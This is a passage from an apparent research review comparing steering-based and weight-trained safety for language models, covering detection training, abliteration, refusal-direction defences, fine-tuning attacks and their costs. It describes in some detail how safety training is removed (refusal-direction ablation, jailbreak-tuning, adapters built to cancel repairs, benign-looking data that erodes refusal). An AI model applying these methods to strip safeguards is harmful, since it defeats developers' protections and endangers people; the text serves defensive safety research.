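where Σ describes how much activations normally vary from prompt to prompt in each direction. In one dimension, this is the added shift divided by the standard deviation. A shift of 1 is hard to notice if activations typically vary by 2, while a shift of 6 stands out. The formula predicts that detection should rise sharply with strength, and on Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0% to 94% when the strength quadrupled. An attacker could stay below the threshold, although a weaker vector would also change the model's behaviour less.

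The detector also recognises only vectors similar to the kind it was trained on. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors by other methods and rescaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 64–96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to vectors from the training method, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. This is a serious gap because Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusals with random vectors, which this training teaches a model to ignore.

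The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the fine-tuning at 90% of its strength kept detection intact but brought accuracy back to only 33.2%. The Qwen models lost much less accuracy.

### Noticing does not bring resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then asked five of the models 150 factual questions while adding steering vectors designed to produce particular wrong answers. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%, and the smallest increase was about 4 percentage points.

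Part of the increase is misleading, because strong steering made many of the original models' answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer.

The researchers also tested Qwen 32B on 100 harmful requests while steering it with a vector that encourages compliance. At every steering strength, the trained version complied 32–36 percentage points more often than the original. But even without steering, it complied with 23% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original, so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from the fine-tuning alone.

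Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that detection and answering use separate computations. In Gemma, later layers gradually rotate the added vector toward a shared direction that triggers the report, but nothing subtracts the vector's effect on the answer. A model that detects steering without resisting it could still serve as an alarm if an operator regularly asked it whether anyone was steering it. An operator who used a safety vector would have to distinguish that vector from an intruder's.

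Building a control into a model from the start doesn't guarantee resistance either. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains models during pretraining to respond to controls for particular concepts. In a test with 50 concepts, subtracting a concept's direction from the activations weakened these controls about as much as it weakened ordinary steering.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models occasionally recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models how-to questions while adding a vector for an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

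Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of the restarts improved the answer, so the model explicitly recovered in 3.8% of steered answers. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. These figures exclude recoveries where the model returned to the question without announcing a mistake.

The model seems able to detect an off-topic answer by reading its own text, without sensing the steering vector. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. Continued steering makes the mistake harder to correct. In the matching test with steering on, the model restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

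Another experiment examined how the model stays on topic after a restart. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage, and 54.5 when it continued its own correction. Relevant text to continue explains about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

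McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward harmful content, and their result may not carry over to it. When an attacker suppresses a model's refusals, the model usually answers the question, so its text would contain no change of subject to notice.

### Why resistance would also block helpful steering

Steering changes a model's activations from h to h + α · v, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength, and the computation is the same whoever chose v. If training taught a model to cancel 80% of any added vector, a hostile vector and the operator's own safety vector would both have a fifth of their usual effect. The operator could compensate by multiplying α by five, but so could an attacker with access to that setting. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model cannot distinguish beneficial from hostile steering.

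Developers could avoid much of this conflict by training a model to keep refusing harmful requests when its refusal direction is removed, without training it to resist changes of tone or format. Such a model might still resist a vector meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, because that vector also pushes away from refusal. The remaining defences take this narrower approach.

### Training refusal without its main direction

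Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt shift a model's activations much as directional ablation does. When they restored the component along the refusal direction to its normal value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Their method, ReFAT, therefore trains the model to refuse with that direction missing. For each harmful request x, it minimises

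loss = −p · log P(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | x)

where p is the share of the time that the direction is removed. A second loss keeps the model helpful on harmless requests. The program keeps recomputing the direction, because training changes it. To reduce the loss, the model has to base its refusals on other information in its activations.

Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT by ablating the refusal direction during generation. ReFAT lowered the attack's success rate from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B. Scores for general ability barely changed. ReFAT sometimes failed against nonsensical strings that made Llama answer in Italian or slang, perhaps because the researchers had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests.

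Latent adversarial training uses a broader set of disturbances. At each step, it searches for the change to the activations that most encourages a harmful answer, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. The training gave Llama 3 8B little protection in the same test, where ablation still succeeded 45.0% of the time.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal mostly in two directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many. This may explain why the trained models became more vulnerable to refusal vectors computed from their own activations, even though they better resisted vectors taken from other models. An attacker with a copy of the trained model would compute a new vector from it, so testing the model with a vector from another model would overstate its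 safety.

### Hiding the refusal direction

Other defences try to spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, presents AMRA, which edits the weights without further training. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W − r rᵀW + a rᵀW

where r is the main direction in which the matrix's outputs differ between harmful and harmless requests, and a is a small random vector. The first two terms on the right are the same edit as abliteration. The last term writes the random vector, or *alias*, in place of the direction removed. Truong then adjusts the later matrices so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal.

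AMRA gave limited protection against abliteration. Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 before the attack, on a scale where higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to refuse. Abliteration lowered its score to 5.7 without AMRA and 7.8 with it. Gemma 2 9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without AMRA and to −1.3 with it, so even with AMRA it lost much of its tendency to refuse. AMRA also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. It doesn't help if the attacker already has the original weights, so a developer has to apply it before the first release.

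*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a misleading one. It alters a few neurons that normally have little influence so that harmful requests make them write a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares average activations then mostly finds this decoy.

Suppose the true difference between harmful and harmless requests is (3, 0) and the decoy adds (0, 12). The attacker measures (3, 12), whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.24. If a later layer writes a refusal signal of (3, 0), removing the attacker's direction from it leaves about (2.8, −0.7), so most of the refusal signal survives.

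The edit takes about two minutes per run on one high-end GPU. It cut the success rate of standard ablation on Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% in six model families. But when the attacker repeatedly removed the decoy and estimated the direction again, attack success reached 65% within eight rounds. The best of the trained defences in the comparison did little better, at 58%.

A defender can add several decoys, but each will be weaker. If the defender spreads a total strength B evenly over k directions, each gets B/√k, so four decoys would each have half the strength of a single one.

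Muhamed and colleagues also retested the older defences on Llama 3 8B. Standard ablation succeeded only 4.4% of the time against ReFAT and 6.8% against latent adversarial training. However, the ReFAT model answered 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the other model answered 21%, compared with 95% for the original. Heretic, an automated tool that searches for the most effective weight edit, succeeded more than 80% of the time against each of these defences, compared with 18% against the decoy.

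### Removing the difference that attackers measure

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, published in November 2026, train a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate. If p is a request's position along that direction, their measure of separability is

d = (mean p for harmful − mean p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

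If the means are 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 4.5. Moving the means to 1.1 and 1 reduces d to 0.005. The formula includes the variances so that the model can't lower d just by shrinking all its activations. Each step trains on the prompts that are still easiest to separate. Other parts of the loss preserve the model's refusals and helpful answers, and train it to refuse even after an attacker has written an agreeable opening to its reply.

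On Llama 3.2 1B, a random harmful request ranked above a random harmless one along the estimated direction 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% of the time after, which is about chance. Another direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it caused few harmful answers. The model still represents the difference between the requests, but its refusals don't depend on the second direction either.

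### Comparing seven defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three were ReFAT, AMRA and latent adversarial training. The others were ART, which also trains a model to keep refusing when a direction is removed; representation rerouting, which diverts the model's internal handling of harmful requests; and Booster, which was designed to protect against harmful fine-tuning.

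Four of the five attacks edit the weights: standard ablation, affine concept editing (which sets the component along the refusal direction to a fixed value), an attack that removes several directions found by a self-organising map, and Heretic. The fifth is prefilling. The table gives average harm scores across the models, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (most harm).

| Defence | Ablation | Affine editing | Several directions | Heretic | Prefilling | Average |
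|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Booster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
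| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Brugere and colleagues found that ReFAT did worse than no defence at all, which conflicts with the results of Yu and colleagues and of Muhamed and colleagues. They retrained every defence with its published settings and let each attack select where in the model to act. ReFAT's benefits may therefore depend heavily on how it is trained and which model it protects. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, ablation still succeeded 57.6% of the time against ReFAT on Mistral 7B.

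### Why a broken model can look safe

A harm score measures whether an answer would help someone do harm, so gibberish scores as safe. If willingness and competence are independent, the share of harmful answers is roughly

harmful answers = willing answers × share of those that make sense

A model that complies with 80% of harmful requests but writes nonsense half the time gives harmful answers to 40% of the requests. A fluent model gets the same harm score if its developer cuts its compliance rate from 80% to 40%.

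Brugere and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers were coherent, how many addressed the question directly, and how many harmless requests the model refused. They combined these into one score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, knowledge kept)

Taking the minimum means a good result on one quality measure can't make up for a bad result on another. "Knowledge kept" is accuracy on a general knowledge test, divided by the original model's accuracy. The next table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with harm averaged over the five attacks.

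| Defence | Harm | Coherent | Direct | Harmless requests not refused | Knowledge test | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 100% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 78.3% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.35 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.2% | 77.7% | 0.61 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 94.9% | 73.5% | 0.55 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.35 | 86.5% | 83.3% | 91.9% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| None | 0.50 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 94.9% | 78.2% | 0.47 |
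| Representation rerouting | 0.52 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 0.46 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 53.8% | 52.7% | 67.0% | 66.3% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 78.2% | 0.29 |

AMRA had the lowest harm score, but nearly half of its answers were incoherent, and it ranks second to last on the combined score for harm and quality. That score also varied widely between runs, so some copies were probably much more damaged than others.

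The same thing happens to INSEP if its developers remove the part of the training that preserves helpful answers. Its average harm falls from 0.06 to 0.03, but its coherence falls from 100% to 59%. Muhamed and colleagues found that after latent adversarial training, ablation never succeeded against Yi 1.5 9B, but the model answered almost no harmless requests and got the lowest possible score on a conversation test.

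Across all eight models, INSEP's combined score averaged 0.80. Representation rerouting came next at 0.56, and the undefended models averaged 0.47. When Brugere and colleagues counted only the most harmful attack on each model, INSEP still came first on seven of the eight.

The comparison favours INSEP in some ways. The attackers estimated the refusal direction from largely the same public prompts that INSEP used for training, although a test with different prompts on one small model gave a similar result. INSEP's training also covers prefilling, one of the five attacks. When prefilling was excluded from the comparison, INSEP still came first on average, but ART moved slightly ahead on Mistral 7B.

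INSEP was weaker against an attacker who also searched for the best prompt position from which to estimate the direction. On Llama 3.2 1B, this attacker reached a harm score of 0.33, compared with 0.80 on the undefended model. Training INSEP on several positions lowered the attacker's score from 0.33 to 0.13.

### Attacks that these studies leave out

The comparison omits the decoy defence, which appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their tests. It also omits attackers who use optimisation to find a new direction on the defended model. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes it harder to attack by estimating a direction but doesn't rule out every attack.

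They also left fine-tuning out of the main comparison, after a side test on Llama 3.2 1B showed that it defeated every defence. After 100 steps of training on harmful material, the harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 with no defence. Four of the seven defences did worse than having no defence. The researchers give this as one reason for the omission, since an attack that defeats every defence can't be used to rank them. But the side test may matter more than the ranking to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights.

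None of the studies of these refusal defences tested an attack that only adds a hostile vector during generation. Yu et al. and Muhamed et al. did change activations during generation, but only by removing a direction. The ablation results for INSEP and AMRA come from weight edits, but they should also hold for removing the direction during generation, because the two methods are equivalent. Affine concept editing comes closest to adding a vector, since it also adds a fixed amount along the direction it removes.

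An added vector could get around these defences because the attacker doesn't have to estimate it from the defended model's harmful and harmless activations. The attacker could get it from the original model or from a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, or could try random vectors until some work. Hiding the refusal direction would not prevent any of these approaches. The defended model might still resist if its refusals no longer depended on the directions those vectors change. A direct test would be to add such vectors to each defended model at several strengths and measure how harmful and how coherent the outputs are.

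## Is safety trained into the weights harder to remove?

It depends on whether the attacker can change the weights. Someone who can't may still be able to delete or reverse a steering signal, but the model's trained-in refusals remain. Someone with a full copy of the model can remove either kind of protection. Leaving out a steering signal takes no work, and removing trained-in refusals often takes only minutes with a free tool. Reported computing costs range from under a dollar to a few hundred dollars.

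### Fine-tuning attacks

The most direct way to undo safety training is to train the model again. An attacker collects harmful requests with willing answers and adjusts the weights until such answers become likely. A method called LoRA makes this cheap. It leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction,

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W.

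*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material to imitate accidents, and one disturbs its activations during generation. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each attack on each model, they searched for the most harmful version that cut accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the version of Qwen3 8B that scored as most harmful after full fine-tuning had fallen from 59% accuracy to 18%.

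Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak. One version of it produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Larger models were no more resistant. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion parameters and 0.81 at 8 billion, while Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion and 0.83 at 8 billion.

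These scores are the worst results from many tries, so they reflect what a determined attacker can achieve. Some models were also not very safe before any attack. The chat version of Mistral 7B, for example, already scored 0.64.

The attack on activations raised harmfulness comparatively little in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. It is the only one of the nine attacks that doesn't change the weights, so in this test changing the weights worked better than interfering during generation. But the test didn't include abliteration or steering vectors, which are more effective ways to interfere.

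Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this among the accident risks of open models, because a company that customises a safe model may not end up with a safe product. In TamperBench, the two attacks that used harmless data brought Llama 3 8B to an average score of 0.35 at their worst settings. An attacker can do much more damage with data that looks harmless but is designed to weaken safety. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that such data cut safety scores by more than 60% on average. Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 88.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.7 after fine-tuning on the designed data.

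### Defences against fine-tuning

Several research groups have tried to make trained-in safety survive further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) focuses on two such defences, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during its own training and teaches the model to prefer refusals even after them.

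SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_harm be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and g_normal the gradient of its loss on ordinary text. One step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by −η · g_harm, where η is the step size, and this changes the loss on ordinary text by about

−η (g_harm · g_normal)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each step toward harmful answers raises the loss on ordinary text. For example, if the dot product is −2 and η is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.2.

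Neither defence prepares a model for abliteration, which takes no training steps. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. RepNoise and Vaccine are two other defences against fine-tuning, while ART trains the model to withstand abliteration.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
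| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Abliteration still succeeded 79–98% of the time despite the defences against fine-tuning. Combining TAR with ART gave the best protection against fine-tuning and nearly the best against abliteration, but both attacks still worked on a large share of requests.

The abliteration figures count an attack on a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit produces a harmful answer. An attacker with their own copy of the model can try all 96, but this takes more work than a single edit. The results for TAR also vary widely within the paper. In the main test, which used a different judge, abliteration succeeded on 26% of one set of requests with TAR, compared with 85% for the undefended model. On another set, the paper reports a success rate against TAR of 33% in one place and 77% in another, though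 it describes the search as the same. The evidence that SEAM fails against abliteration is therefore strong, while TAR may help considerably.

TAR also makes models less capable. Kuo and colleagues found that it cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%. The public TAR model that Hossain and colleagues tested scored about 18% on a harder test, compared with 45% for the original, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. TAR lowered the worst attack's harm score by only 0.12.

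Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack, a short fine-tuning run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After they tuned the Booster defence for this attack, the harm score on Qwen3 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every defence they tuned still allowed scores of at least 0.82. Such defences may stop a careless or half-hearted attacker, but they don't stop one who keeps training. Hossain and colleagues also note that defence papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred.

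### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

In March 2026, the security company Alice tested abliteration on five safety-trained open models, putting 110 harmful requests to each. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) reports that, overall, the models complied with 5.8% of the requests before the edit and 98.0% after it.

Some practitioners believe that the newest models resist the standard edit, which removes a refusal direction. One of them, who developed a newer method called arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), argues that the standard edit often fails on recent releases, whereas ARA still works. ARA adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that the matrix's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction.

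*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited every model with ARA and with three or four direction-based methods, giving each method the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's answers to harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests. The two "change" columns are in percentage points, and a positive number means the newer model kept more of its refusals than the older one.

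| Older and newer release | Refusals before editing | Change, direction-based edits | Change, ARA | Fewest refusals left in newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 | 4.0% |
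| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 | 18.0% |

After direction-based edits, the newer models retained between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones, with no uniform trend. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well, since direction-based edits became much less effective and ARA did not. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA lost more of its effect than the older methods did. Gemma's rise in retained refusal came entirely from a set of malicious coding requests that Young compiled. On the public request sets, the newer Gemma was slightly easier to edit than the older one.

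Chance explains some of these differences. When Young repeated the edits on the two small Qwen models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, and in one case by 25. The 14-point increase for ARA also disappeared in the repeat. Only the OLMo increase for direction-based edits was clearly distinguishable from this variation under both of Young's statistical models.

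The last column matters more to an attacker, who needs only one method to work. On Gemma 4, ARA removed nearly every refusal even though one direction-based method removed none. A persistent attacker can also do more than Young's limits suggest. Edited versions of Qwen 3.8 and Olmo 3.1 that other people had published refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, respectively, and their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals'. A separate classifier labeled about 75% of the non-refusals in the four larger pairs as harmful.

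The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point has called for testing a model's resistance to abliteration before its developer releases it openly. Young's results suggest that such a test should try several methods, because a model can resist one and fail completely against another.

### Cost, time and skill

The reported costs of removing safety training have been low for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 attack that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B with LoRA for under $200. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that a fine-tuning attack on Kimi K2.5, which was among the strongest open models in April 2026,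 used less than $500 of computing. These figures cover only computing and come from models of very different sizes, so they don't show whether tampering is becoming cheaper.

Abliteration is also quick, and it requires less skill than it used to. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used the automated tool Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware. An expert quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* says this was once a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. A cheap laptop can handle only small models, but people who want a large one can download a version that somebody else has already edited.

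Abliteration takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and also seems to do less damage to the model. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with jailbreak-tuning on six models. On average, the abliterated models were 39.5% less likely to invent facts than the jailbreak-tuned ones and kept 11.2% more of their helpfulness. They were also 6.1% more capable of assisting with cyberattacks.

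### Would it help to train safety in earlier?

Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned most of what it knows, and starting earlier might make safe behaviour harder to remove. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested part of this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems face tempting situations and behave well. The models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of short scenarios. The share of unsafe choices fell from 45% to 9% on scenarios related to the added documents, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios the documents did not cover.

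The benefit remained after ordinary safety training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that had received only the safety training. The benefit also remained after harmless fine-tuning.

However, starting the training earlier, with the extra documents, did not prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material. Tice and colleagues report this as a negative result and suggest that a more thorough version of their method might do better. Their models were small, and the main tests were multiple-choice questions, which measure what a model tends to choose, not how it would act in a long task.

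Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may be a more durable safeguard than training it to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing whole scientific fields from the training data can make safeguards more durable, but removing examples of toxicity or of compliance with harmful requests does not. Abliteration can stop a model from refusing, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. The evidence is mixed, though, since filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Filtering is also harder where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, as in computer security.

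### Attacker by attacker

The table compares an unaligned model protected only by a steering signal with a model protected only by safety trained into its weights.

| Attacker's access | Effort and skill to defeat a steering signal | Effort and skill to defeat trained-in safety | Can the operator notice? | What remains if the protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Little if a published jailbreak works, much more if not | The same | Yes, by monitoring requests | Both protections still apply to the next request |
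| Hosted interface | Trivial if users can adjust the signal, very hard if they can't | A small fine-tuning job, where the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes, because settings and training data pass through the provider | Other customers keep their protection |
| Supplied artefact | High skill to poison a vector discreetly | Low skill to republish an altered model, high skill to defeat a hub's repairs | Only with thorough testing | Only the operator's other safeguards |
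| Control of the server | Editing one number or file | Replacing the model or adding a hostile vector | Only if someone else verifies the weights, signal and settings | Unaligned model if the signal goes, most refusals if only the add-ons go |
| Full copy of the model | None | Minutes with an automated tool, and little skill | No | Only the gaps in the model's knowledge |

When attackers can only send prompts, neither steering nor safety trained into the weights has a clear advantage against jailbreaks. The best result for steering comes from *FineSteer* (2026), which builds a different vector for each request and stopped every attempt by three well-known jailbreaks on three models. Fixed vectors did worse, especially when the attacker hid the request in a cipher or computer code. Steering can also make jailbreaks more effective, as Goyal and Daumé found with vectors meant to reduce needless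 refusals.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary safety training has less effect on the later parts of an answer. Further training aimed at those parts cut attack success by 48–98% on Llama and Qwen models. This result can't be compared directly with FineSteer's because the tests used different attacks.

**Hosted interface.** A steering signal is harder to remove than trained-in safety if the operator locks its settings, because fine-tuning services let customers change the weights, or at least a private copy of them. *Illusory Safety* (February 2025) reported that jailbreak-tuning removed the safeguards from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, despite the providers' moderation. Those models are now old, but the problem applies to any service that lets customers fine-tune without catching the harmful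 data. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* reported that fine-tuning on specially designed harmless data also weakened refusal in three closed models. A filter that looks for harmful text would catch little of that data.

Vectors and adapters from an outside supplier can weaken safety, whether it is applied at inference time or trained into the weights. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* showed that even a vector made without malicious intent can help jailbreaks succeed. The equivalent for weights is an adapter, a small file of weight changes such as those LoRA produces. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a system that sites hosting adapters could use to repair unsafe ones automatically. For one adapter, the repair cut the share of harmful questions the model answered from 82.5% to 2.5%. When an attacker prepared the same adapter in advance to cancel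 the repair, the model answered 85.0%.

The attack had to move the adapter against the direction of the expected repair, whereas genuine safety training moved adapters in the same direction as the repair. Anyone with a trusted version of the adapter could therefore detect the attack by comparing the two, but a user who downloads an adapter from a stranger often has no trusted version.

Safety trained into the weights has its clearest advantage against an intruder who can switch off the inference-time add-ons but not replace the model. In the worked example with log-odds, a weight-aligned model still refuses almost every harmful request after the add-ons are switched off. If the intruder adds a hostile vector, the outcome depends on the vector. The strongest setting that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried on the original Qwen 2.5 32B raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to only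 13%. The insecure-code vector that Cao and colleagues used on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size did far more damage.

An attacker with a full copy of the model needs only a download and some minutes of computing to remove trained-in safety, but even this small obstacle may matter. Many users take a model as it comes, so trained-in safety works for them even if they would never install a separate safety file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

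### The case for each

The best argument for weight-level safety is that every copy of the model includes it, even copies the developer will never see. It needs no extra file or program, so an operator can't forget to install it. If a developer relied on a steering signal instead and someone stole the weights, the thief would have an unaligned model.

The best argument for keeping the steering signal on a server is that the operator can try a change on a few users and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Safety training is more expensive to revise, and *Safety Context Injection* (2026) warns that it may not keep pace with new jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can also replace the whole model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Casper and colleagues contrast that withdrawal with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open model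 that OpenAI could not recall and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

A steering signal kept on a server can also stay secret. Outsiders who see only the steered model's answers have to estimate the signal, whereas publishing a base model with its aligned version reveals an implicit reward that an attacker can reverse. The secrecy and control last only while the server is secure, and they don't help with an open release, where any user can leave the signal out.

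### Using both

An operator who runs a model on its own server can combine safety training in the weights with an inference-time reward. In the worked example, the weight-aligned model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and adding the defender's 2-point reward lowers this to about 0.14%. If an intruder deletes the reward, compliance returns to 1%. If a customer instead fine-tunes away the safety training but can't change the reward, compliance rises to 24%, compared with 70% without the reward.

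This calculation assumes that one attack doesn't defeat both layers. A refusal vector is a poor second layer because it acts along much the same direction as the trained-in refusals. An intruder who ablates that direction during generation removes both the model's own refusal signal and the operator's vector. A reward model that reads the finished text doesn't depend on the attacked model's activations, so it could still reject a harmful answer, and the intruder would then need a second attack.

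Steering can also repair a model that has lost its safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds a safety vector to fine-tuned models, limiting it to a small set of safety-related directions so that it interferes less with other abilities. A company that customises an open model could use such a vector to recover some of the safety lost by accident, but it would not protect against someone who had removed the safety deliberately.

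One layer of defense can hide faults in another. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers tried to restore a model's safety by training it with a guardrail in its context. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, earned the highest average reward during this training, but the model was no safer than before on new requests without the guardrail. Anyone who tested it only with the guardrail would have thought the training had worked. Operators should therefore test the trained model with every add-on switched off, then test the add-ons on a model whose refusals have been removed.

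### The missing experiment

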